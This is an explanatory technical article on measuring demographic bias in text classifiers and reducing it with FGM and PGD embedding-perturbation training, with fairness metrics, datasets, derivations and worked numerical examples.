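# Reducing demographic bias in language models with FGM and PGD adversarial training

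## What demographic bias in a language model is and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts something, such as the next word or a label like "toxic" or "nurse". The model has demographic bias if its prediction depends on a trait such as gender, race or nationality where the trait should make no difference. Researchers call such a trait a protected attribute.

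One group of methods for reducing bias comes from research on robustness, which studies how well a model performs when its input changes slightly. The fast gradient method (FGM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) find small changes to a model's numerical representation of a text that most worsen its output. The model then trains on the altered representations. Some researchers use this training to make models rely less on gender or race. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how bias is measured, because common measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

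### How a model turns text into a prediction

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers. Training adjusts these vectors, and words with similar uses tend to end up near one another. Further layers, together called the encoder, combine the token embeddings into one embedding of the whole text. A last layer turns this embedding into a probability for each possible answer.

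The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct occupation a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters), how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step length. The gradient can also be computed for the embedding of a particular text. It then points in the direction in which a small shift of the embedding would raise the loss fastest, and FGM and PGD use this direction.

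Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further, usually on a modest set of labelled examples. The model starts fine-tuning with the associations it learned from the general text, including those between jobs and genders.

### How a model picks up a demographic shortcut

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected online biographies, removed the opening sentence that names the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. When so few surgeons are women, "he" is weak evidence for "surgeon" and "she" is weak evidence against it. Giving the pronoun some weight therefore lowers the classifier's average loss, so it can learn to use gender without being instructed to. The pronoun is likely to matter most where the rest of the biography is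 ambiguous, for instance between a physician and a surgeon.

Their simplest classifier used only a record of which words occur in the text (a "bag of words"). It recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. A recruiter who relied on it would see a pool of correctly identified surgeons in which the share of women is

$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

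or 11.6%, down from 14.6%. The pattern held well beyond surgeons: across the 28 occupations, the classifier's advantage for women correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated screening, with the people whom the classifier recognised in one round forming the candidate pool for the next, and the smaller group shrank round after round.

Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. A separate bag-of-words classifier could still predict gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% of the time, on a sample where guessing would give 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" served as proxies, and too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. One advantage of working on embeddings is that nobody has to list these words.

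Balanced training data does not keep demographic information out of a model's embeddings either. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with black and white authors equally common in both classes. A second classifier could still identify the author's race from the network's embeddings 64.5% of the time. However, information in an embedding may not affect the prediction, and the measures that follow are all based on predictions.

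### Comparing groups

Write $A$ for the protected attribute (0 or 1), $Y$ for the true answer and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer. Demographic parity requires the model to give the positive answer equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

US employment regulators use a looser test, the "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Demographic parity is stricter, as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes, because the rates have to be equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, find demographic parity badly flawed. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. And if the outcome being predicted is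 more common in one group, a model that is always right violates parity.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares only people who share the same true answer:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the $y=1$ case) and equal false positive rates (the $y=0$ case). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the first. The choice between them depends on which mistakes hurt people. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) uses equal opportunity for occupations, where the harm is a missed job match, and equalized odds for toxic comments, because a false positive can silence someone.

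Models rarely meet these conditions exactly, so experiments report the size of the shortfall. The TPR gap for class $y$ and group $g$ is

$$\text{Gap}_{g,y} = \text{TPR}_{g,y} - \text{TPR}_{g',y}, \qquad \text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=g, Y=y)$$

where $g'$ is the other group. Here are invented counts for a test on 500 men and 500 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 100 | 20 |
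| Surgeons whom the model labels "surgeon" | 80 | 12 |
| People in other jobs | 400 | 480 |
| People in other jobs whom the model labels "surgeon" | 20 | 24 |

The true positive rate is 80/100 = 0.80 for men and 12/20 = 0.60 for women, so the TPR gap for women is −0.20 and the model fails equal opportunity. The false positive rate is 0.05 for both groups (20/400 for men and 24/480 for women), so the model fails equalized odds only because it misses a larger share of the surgeons who are women.

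Measured by demographic parity, the model in the same table is less biased than a model that makes no mistakes. It labels 100 of 500 men (20%) and 36 of 500 women (7.2%) as surgeons, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. A model that made no mistakes would label 20% of the men and 4% of the women as surgeons, a difference of 16 points.

With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, some positive and some negative. *Null It Out* (2020) follows earlier work in condensing them into a root mean square over the set of classes $C$:

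$$\text{Gap}_g^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \text{Gap}_{g,y}^2}$$

Squaring stops opposite gaps from cancelling. If women have a gap of −0.20 among surgeons and +0.20 among nurses, the plain average is zero, but the root mean square is 0.20. The root mean square also gives large gaps extra weight and counts a rare occupation as much as a common one. *Null It Out* reports a root mean square gap of 0.184 on the biographies for a simple classifier that uses embeddings from BERT, a Google language model from 2018.

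Other summaries are also used, and their values are not interchangeable. Pruksachatkun and colleagues sum the absolute differences between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate, $\sum_z |\text{TPR}_z - \text{TPR}_{\text{overall}}|$, do the same for false positive rates, and add the two sums to get their equalized-odds score. This score tends to grow with the number of groups. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) reports the standard deviation of accuracy across nine identity groups.

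### Changing only the demographic words

A counterfactual measure looks at one text at a time. It replaces "she" with "he", or "gay" with "straight", leaves everything else alone, and records whether the prediction moves. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the set of altered versions of a text $x$, and $f(x)$ for the label that the model predicts. Counterfactual consistency is the share of texts whose label survives every alteration:

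$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = f(x_i) \text{ for every } x' \in \Phi(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that swapping the gender words changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, a consistency of 94.5%. With averaged word embeddings, 12.2% of predictions changed.

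The score depends heavily on how many altered versions of each text are tested. Without fairness training, Yurochkin and Sun's classifiers scored 94% on biographies, where each text has one swapped version, and 62% on toxic comments, where the label had to stay the same across 50 identity terms.

Labels hide movement that stops short of the decision threshold. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, therefore compare probabilities. Their counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap for one text is the average change across its altered versions, with $p(x)$ as the probability that the text is toxic:

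$$\text{CTF}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |p(x) - p(x')|$$

The score for a dataset is the mean over all texts that have an altered version, and lower is better. Their baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely, a difference of 0.96 for that pair. Yurochkin and Sun use the name "CTF score" for different measures. For comments, they compute the standard deviation of the toxicity probability across the 50 versions. For biographies, they compute the squared distance between the two lists of occupation probabilities. CTF scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

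Some swaps should change the model's answer. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so a model that must treat the two alike will miss some abuse. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and concentrate their evaluation on non-toxic comments, where they expect fewer asymmetric pairs.

### Passing one kind of measure and failing the other

Garg and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy equalized odds and fail the counterfactual test completely, because a group measure is computed only on combinations of words that occur in the data. For example, in a test set, every female surgeon's biography might mention children's hospitals and every male surgeon's might mention sports injuries. A classifier that answers "surgeon" only for "she" with "children's hospital" or "he" with "sports injuries" would recognise every surgeon and nobody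 else, so all the group gaps would be zero. If the pronouns were swapped, it would miss every surgeon.

Conversely, a classifier that ignores pronouns and predicts "surgeon" whenever a text mentions "sports injuries" makes the same prediction when the pronouns are swapped. But if that phrase appears in every male surgeon's text and no female surgeon's, the classifier identifies all the men and none of the women.

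Real models show milder versions of both. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a recurrent neural network gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no TPR gap. Garg and colleagues replaced all identity terms with a single placeholder, which reduced the CTF gap on non-toxic comments from 0.140 to zero for the terms they replaced. The average difference in true positive rate between identity groups rose from 0.082 to 0.114, although the difference in true negative rate fell by half. An experiment that reports only one kind of measure therefore doesn't establish how the model performs on the other.

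### The datasets that recur

**Bias in Bios** contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover 28 occupations, the largest being professor (118,400 biographies) and the smallest rapper (1,406). De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, so the label is binary. Later experiments use somewhat different versions, often one with 393,423 biographies because some of the original pages had disappeared.

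The dialectal tweets corpus comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which gathered 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million US users. Users did not state their race, so the researchers matched each tweet's location to a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people and fitted a statistical model to the area's racial make-up and the tweet's wording. The labels "African American English" and "Standard American English" are therefore estimates of the tweet's language. They are at best a rough proxy for the author's race, since not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American.

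Elazar and Goldberg turned the corpus into a sentiment task. They kept tweets for which the race estimate was more than 80% confident, used happy and sad emojis as the sentiment labels, and deleted the emojis from the text. *Null It Out* varied the amount of bias in the training data. At a ratio of 0.5, both dialects are equally common among happy and sad tweets. At 0.8, African American English accounts for 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Disentangling Social Bias from Task-Oriented Representations with Adversarial Attack*, reran this set-up with updated evaluation scripts because the published figures contained mistakes. The test set was always balanced, but without debiasing the TPR gap rose from 0.14 at a ratio of 0.5 to 0.40 at 0.8. Controlling the bias in the training data makes cause and effect unusually clear, but the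 task is artificial.

**Jigsaw toxicity** consists of about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had at least ten people rate each comment. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, and about 8% of comments count as toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that 450,000 comments are also labeled for the identities they mention. This dataset groups comments by whom they are about, such as Muslims or women, regardless of who wrote them. The other two datasets define groups by the people described or by the author's estimated dialect. An older set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments, which Garg and colleagues used for training, also carries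 Jigsaw's name.

These all test classifiers, but most people now use language models as chatbots. Evidence on newer models is harder to reduce to one number for demographic bias. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used automated agents to vary cues such as a patient's background, language or emotional tone in questions to 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents got biased answers in more than 85% of tests on average. That figure combines demographic cues with others, and the agents kept adapting their attacks, so it measures how vulnerable the models are to such attacks and is weak evidence of how often bias appears in ordinary use.

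### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In the robustness literature, an adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to cause errors, and adversarial training means training the model to answer correctly despite the change. FGM and PGD are adversarial training methods in this sense. The "adversary" is a calculation that uses the gradient to choose a small vector, called a perturbation, and adds it to the embedding.

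In the fairness literature, "adversarial" often refers to a second neural network. Elazar and Goldberg train an adversary network to predict race from the encoder's output, while training the encoder to do its own task well and make the adversary fail. This method does not perturb the text or its embedding. Researchers usually call it "adversarial debiasing", but Pruksachatkun and colleagues list it in their results as "Adversarial Training", the term Yurochkin and Sun use for training on perturbed inputs.

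The method of Wang and colleagues is easy to confuse with an adversary network because it perturbs embeddings but also has a second classifier that predicts race or gender. Wang and colleagues use the gradient of that classifier's loss to compute a perturbation and to update the classifier's own top layers, but not the shared encoder. With an adversary network, the reversed gradient updates the encoder itself.

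## How FGM and PGD compute a perturbation to an embedding

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on each text as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that a small perturbation of the text's embedding can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this goal for images as a min-max problem. For embeddings it becomes

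$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(e,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, e+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $y$ the correct answer, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the perturbation size. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the worst loss within distance $\epsilon$ of the embedding, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring that worst loss down. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a typical neural network, so FGM and PGD approximate it with gradients. $L$ is usually the task loss, though some debiasing methods use a different one.

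### One step: FGM and FGSM

Over a short enough distance, a smooth loss changes almost in a straight line:

$$L(e+\delta) \approx L(e) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_e L$$

$L(e)$ does not depend on $\delta$, so the best perturbation is the one that makes $g \cdot \delta$ largest. This product equals $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. It peaks when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$ and has the full permitted length, which gives FGM:

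$$\delta_{\text{FGM}} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon\|g\|$. Dividing the gradient $g$ by its norm $\|g\|$ gives the step a length of exactly $\epsilon$, so the gradient affects only the step's direction.

FGSM follows from the same approximation with a different limit. Suppose each coordinate may move by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the total length. Then $g \cdot \delta$ is a sum of separate terms $g_i\delta_i$, and each term is largest when its coordinate moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:

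$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$$

The predicted rise is now $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

For example, an embedding might have two coordinates, $e = (0.6, -0.2)$, with a gradient $g = (3, -4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so FGM moves the embedding by $0.5 \times (3, -4)/5 = (0.3, -0.4)$.

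| | FGM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Perturbed embedding | (0.9, −0.6) | (1.1, −0.7) |
| Length of perturbation | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Predicted rise in loss | 2.5 | 3.5 |

FGSM raises the loss more than FGM here only because its perturbation is longer. If that perturbation were shortened to a length of 0.5, it would raise the loss by about 2.47, slightly less than FGM's.

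The difference in length between FGM and FGSM perturbations grows with the number of coordinates. If no coordinate of the gradient is zero, an FGSM perturbation has length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For a single token in BERT-base, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, that is about 28 times $\epsilon$. A value of $\epsilon$ that works for one method can therefore give very low accuracy with the other. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, trained a classifier on 1,000 questions from bank customers. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the classifier reached 68.3% accuracy with FGM's normalised step and 4.4% with FGSM's sign step. The sign step was most accurate at $\epsilon = 0.0001$, with 72.9%, and the normalised step at $\epsilon = 1$, with 70.2%.

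### Several steps: PGD

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the perturbation gets longer. PGD takes shorter steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_e L(\theta, e + \delta_t, y)$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps the perturbation $\delta$ within the allowed region. If $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$, $\Pi$ leaves it unchanged; otherwise, $\Pi$ shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The steps increase the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, so the word "descent" in PGD's name still applies.

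Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the allowed region, took steps using the sign of the gradient, and limited the change to each coordinate. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave the form above for text, which limits the length of the whole perturbation.

On the same example, PGD can take three steps of length 0.3, starting from a zero perturbation. If the loss is exactly linear, the gradient is (3, −4) everywhere. The first step gives (0.18, −0.24), which is within the limit of 0.5. The second would give (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6, so the projection multiplies it by 0.5/0.6 to get (0.3, −0.4). The third step exceeds the limit in the same direction, and the projection returns the perturbation to (0.3, −0.4), which FGM reaches with one gradient instead of three.

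The outcome changes if the loss is nonlinear. Suppose that a perturbation $(a, b)$ raises the loss by $3a - 4b + 5a^2$. The gradient at the start is still $(3, -4)$, but it turns towards the first coordinate as $a$ grows.

| Perturbation after | Linear loss | Curved loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (0.18, −0.24) | (0.18, −0.24) |
| Step 2 | (0.30, −0.40) | (0.34, −0.36) |
| Step 3 | (0.30, −0.40) | (0.38, −0.33) |

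On the curved loss, FGM's perturbation of (0.3, −0.4) raises the loss by 2.95, and the three PGD steps raise it by 3.16. Extra steps help only where the gradient changes direction within the allowed region. They do not help with logistic regression under a length limit, even though its loss is curved, because its gradient always points along the same line.

How much a real network's loss curves over a perturbation depends on the perturbation's maximum size, $\epsilon$, and on how the network was trained. Mądry and colleagues found that for small $\epsilon$, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to give results close to PGD's. With large $\epsilon$, image classifiers they had trained on FGSM examples showed no resistance to PGD.

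*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports similar evidence from attacks on the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. After ordinary training, ten PGD steps raised the loss by 1.642, and the loss from a one-step attack differed from the ten-step loss by 0.907. After the strongest adversarial training, the ten-step increase was 0.362 and the difference was 0.041. A one-step attack is therefore a poor estimate of the worst case for an ordinary model, but a much better one for a model already trained on perturbations.

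### From images to text

FGSM came first. Researchers had already shown that changes too small to see could make an image classifier fail, but finding them took a slow search for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks fail this way because they respond almost linearly to their inputs. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large one. This explanation led to FGSM, which finds the changes fast enough to make training on them practical. A network trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images of handwritten digits had an error rate of 17.9% on FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training.

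A text classifier's raw input is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore applies the perturbation to the word embeddings, where small changes are possible, using the normalised step now known as FGM. The alternative is to replace words, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues point out that without human checks it is hard to know whether a replacement preserves the correct label, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

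The perturbed point need not be the embedding of any word, so no user could type it. For that reason, Miyato and colleagues used their method as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely, rather than presenting it as a defence against attackers.

The direction of the perturbation matters. In tests on film reviews, every version of adversarial training beat every version that used random noise. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages about 0.03 in absolute value. To a first approximation, a random perturbation therefore changes the loss about 3% as much as an FGM perturbation of the same length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

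An embedding perturbation can produce embeddings that no text produces, so Zhu, Cheng and colleagues call it strictly stronger than a change to the text. This holds only if $\epsilon$ is large enough to also reach the embeddings that real edits produce, and it often isn't. For example, deleting the "a" from "card" makes the tokenizer split the word into "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are far from the original. When Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier on words with a deleted letter, embedding perturbations during training raised its accuracy only from 60.7% to 60.8%. Replacing "he" with "she" also moves the embedding a fixed distance, so training with an $\epsilon$ smaller than that distance gives no guarantee about the swap.

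Moving to embeddings created another problem because training can change their scale, whereas pixels have a fixed range. If training makes every embedding ten times longer and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the model's predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of length 0.5 has a tenth of its former effect. The model would appear robust without having become any less sensitive to relative changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this when they perturbed the inner layers of image networks, where units with no upper limit on their output produced larger outputs.

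Miyato and colleagues prevented it by normalising the embeddings, so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 across the vocabulary, with common words counting for more:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \text{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(v)}}$$

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues instead leave BERT's embeddings as they are. Elimadi sets $\epsilon$ to a fraction of the average embedding length in the current batch, so that the size of the perturbations scales with it.

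### Names and signs

Authors use these names inconsistently. "FGM" usually means the normalised step. For example, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes With Knowledge Graphs* (Teng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) credits FGM to Miyato and colleagues and contrasts it with the sign method, which it writes as "FSGM". According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the normalised step has also been called "Fast Gradient L2".

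The term "fast gradient value" (FGV) is used less consistently. Some authors use it for the normalised step, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines it with the raw gradient. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints $\epsilon$ times the raw gradient, with no sign function, under the name FGSM.

Without normalisation, the step in the two-coordinate example is $\epsilon g$ = (1.5, −2.0), which has length 2.5, five times the intended limit. The length of a raw step also varies from text to text, and it shrinks as the model becomes confident and its gradients get smaller. A paper's formula is a more reliable guide than the method's name to whether the step is normalised.

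A minus sign in front of the formula usually means that the gradient is of something other than the loss. Miyato and colleagues write $\delta = -\epsilon g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood, $\log p(y \mid e)$. Cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the two minus signs cancel and the step is identical to FGM.

The minus sign changes the method only in a targeted attack, which aims to make the model give a particular wrong answer $t$. The perturbation then has to lower the loss computed for $t$, so it goes against the gradient (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

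### The training loop and its cost

A forward pass computes the model's prediction and loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients. One backward pass can supply the gradient for the embedding as well as for the parameters at almost no extra cost. Training with FGM on one batch of texts looks like this:

```
e     = embed(texts)
loss  = L(model(e), labels)        # first forward pass
backward(loss)                     # gradients for parameters and for e
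g     = gradient of loss for e

delta = epsilon * g / length(g)    # FGM step
e     = e + delta                  # perturb
adv   = L(model(e), labels)        # second forward pass
backward(adv)                      # adds to the parameter gradients

e     = e - delta                  # restore the embedding
update parameters with the summed gradients
clear all gradients
```

If the code adds the perturbation to the model's stored table of embeddings rather than to a temporary copy, the restoring line is needed to keep each perturbation from becoming a permanent part of the model. The loop treats `delta` as a constant during the second backward pass, so no gradient flows back through the calculation that produced it.

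FGM needs two forward-backward passes per batch, while ordinary training needs one. PGD needs $K + 1$, one for each of its $K$ perturbation steps and one to train the model on the perturbed embeddings. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) also gives this count, which is $K$ more passes than ordinary training. Some papers count only the $K$ passes that build the perturbation, so they describe PGD training as $K$ times slower.

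The methods also use the losses differently. In the standard versions that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, FGM adds the clean and perturbed losses, as in the loop above, while PGD trains only on the loss after the last step. FreeLB, the method of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, saves a pass by collecting the parameter gradients during every PGD step and updating the model with their average.

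Training BERT-base for one pass through a set of film-review sentences took 902 seconds with five-step PGD and 781 seconds with five-step FreeLB. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces training time further by using each backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It trains on each batch several times in a row and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data.

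### How large the perturbation should be

Whether a value of $\epsilon$ is large depends on the scale of the embeddings and the length of the text. Miyato and colleagues found that $\epsilon = 5$ worked very well on film reviews. Their limit applies to all the word embeddings of a review joined into one vector, and the average review has 239 words, so a perturbation spread evenly moves each word's embedding by $5/\sqrt{239} \approx 0.32$. Their normalised embeddings had 256 coordinates and so a typical length of about 16, which makes the shift about 2% of that length. Elimadi applied the limit to each token separately, at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

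Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the PGD step length for BERT-base on the film-review sentences. They set $\epsilon$ to the number of steps times the step length, so longer steps also meant a larger perturbation. As the steps grew, accuracy under attack rose and accuracy on clean text fell, until training failed to converge. Their main comparison used a step length of 0.04 and tested the models with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes:

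| | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, ordinary training | 92.3 | 8.1 |
| Film-review sentences, FreeLB | 92.2 | 10.0 |
| Film-review sentences, PGD | 89.1 | 13.0 |
| News topics, ordinary training | 91.9 | 20.5 |
| News topics, FreeLB | 91.2 | 32.3 |
| News topics, PGD | 90.8 | 37.2 |

On the film reviews, PGD lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by 4.8, a poor trade-off given that TextFooler's attacks still succeed most of the time. On news topics, it lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points and raised accuracy under attack by 16.7. FreeLB lost less clean accuracy and gained less robustness, as expected, because it also trains on the milder perturbations from the intermediate steps. More steps did not always help. With the total perturbation size fixed at 0.4, Zhu, Liu and colleagues got the highest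 accuracy under attack with five or six steps.

Small perturbations can improve clean accuracy, especially when data is scarce. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned on the bank customers' questions with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Sign-step perturbations raised accuracy from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the training data, but only from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it, which is within the variation between runs. A step that is too long can lower the loss, because the gradient is accurate only near the embedding. When this happens, Cohen and colleagues' code divides $\epsilon$ by ten and tries again.

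Measuring accuracy on one task can miss a decline on another. All of Elimadi's adversarially trained models stayed above 99% at choosing which of two names completes a sentence. On a second task, in which the model should favour years later than a given start year, the score fell from 0.671 after ordinary training to 0.442 at the strongest adversarial setting, where 0 means no useful signal. The score fell steadily as the models became more robust.

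## Perturbing against the task loss, without demographic labels

The simplest way to use FGM or PGD against bias is to apply the method unchanged from ordinary robustness training. The perturbation is chosen to raise the task loss, and calculating it requires no labels for gender, race or nationality. The hope is that a model trained to give nearly the same output when its embeddings shift slightly will also do so when "he" becomes "she" or one surname replaces another.

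Perturbing against the task loss requires no demographic labels, list of gendered words or prior knowledge of which groups the model treats badly, so one training run could in principle reduce several biases at once. The mathematics partly supports this, but it also predicts that the training will weaken the model's reliance on legitimate evidence as well as on shortcuts.

### Why it might help

On the straight-line approximation, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss for the embedding. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore minimises approximately

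$$L(e) + \epsilon\|g\|$$

The second term penalises the length of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived this penalty for image classifiers in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They showed that averaging the clean and perturbed losses halves the penalty, to $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|$, and that FGSM penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates instead of its length. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) gives a more general version, whose approximation error shrinks faster than $\epsilon$.

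Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested how much of adversarial training's effect the gradient penalty accounts for. They trained some networks on small photographs with the penalty added directly to the loss, others with one-step perturbations, and others with seven-step PGD. All had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, so the penalty accounts for most of the effect in these image networks.

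The link to bias comes from treating a word swap as a perturbation. If $s$ is the vector from the embedding of the original text to the embedding of the swapped text, then

$$L(e+s) - L(e) \approx g \cdot s = \|g\|\,\|s\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the swap. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the swap can raise the loss by at most about $\|g\|\,\|s\|$. Halving the gradient's length halves this limit for every possible swap, including swaps that nobody thought to test. The argument assumes that the swap is short enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, and replacing a whole name may not be.

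### Why the penalty can miss the bias

A shorter gradient lowers the most that a swap could do, but the actual effect also depends on the angle. Training can shorten the gradient while leaving its demographic part alone. For example, an occupation classifier might rely on two directions, one carrying evidence about a person's qualifications and the other about gender:

| | Gradient (qualifications, gender) | Length |
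|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | (4, 1) | 4.12 |
| Gender ignored entirely | (4, 0) | 4.00 |
| Qualifications weighted 3% less | (3.87, 1) | 4.00 |

The penalty falls by the same amount in the last two rows, but only ignoring gender removes the bias. Because the length is the square root of a sum of squares, the penalty pushes each component toward zero in proportion to its size, so it pushes four times as hard on qualifications as on gender. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) reports that, for linear classifiers, this kind of training likewise penalises the norm of the whole weight vector without singling out any direction.

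The ordinary loss determines which component shrinks. If gender adds little to accuracy on the training data, the model can stop using it with little increase in that loss, and the bias falls. But when gender is a strong predictor, as dialect is when African American English makes up 80% of the happy tweets, dropping it raises the ordinary loss, so training favors keeping it. The method should therefore work worst on the most biased training data.

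The penalty also applies to the change in loss per unit of distance, so it does the least to discourage the model from relying on demographic words whose embeddings are far apart. Suppose that swapping a pronoun changes the loss by 1. If the two versions of the text are 10 units apart, the gradient in that direction need only be 0.1, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the penalty for that direction alone is 0.05. If they are 1 unit apart, the penalty is 0.5.

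FGSM instead acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute values, which pushes every nonzero coordinate toward zero equally hard and so can remove a weak one completely. It could remove a weak gender shortcut this way, but only if gender had its own coordinate, which there is usually no reason to expect.

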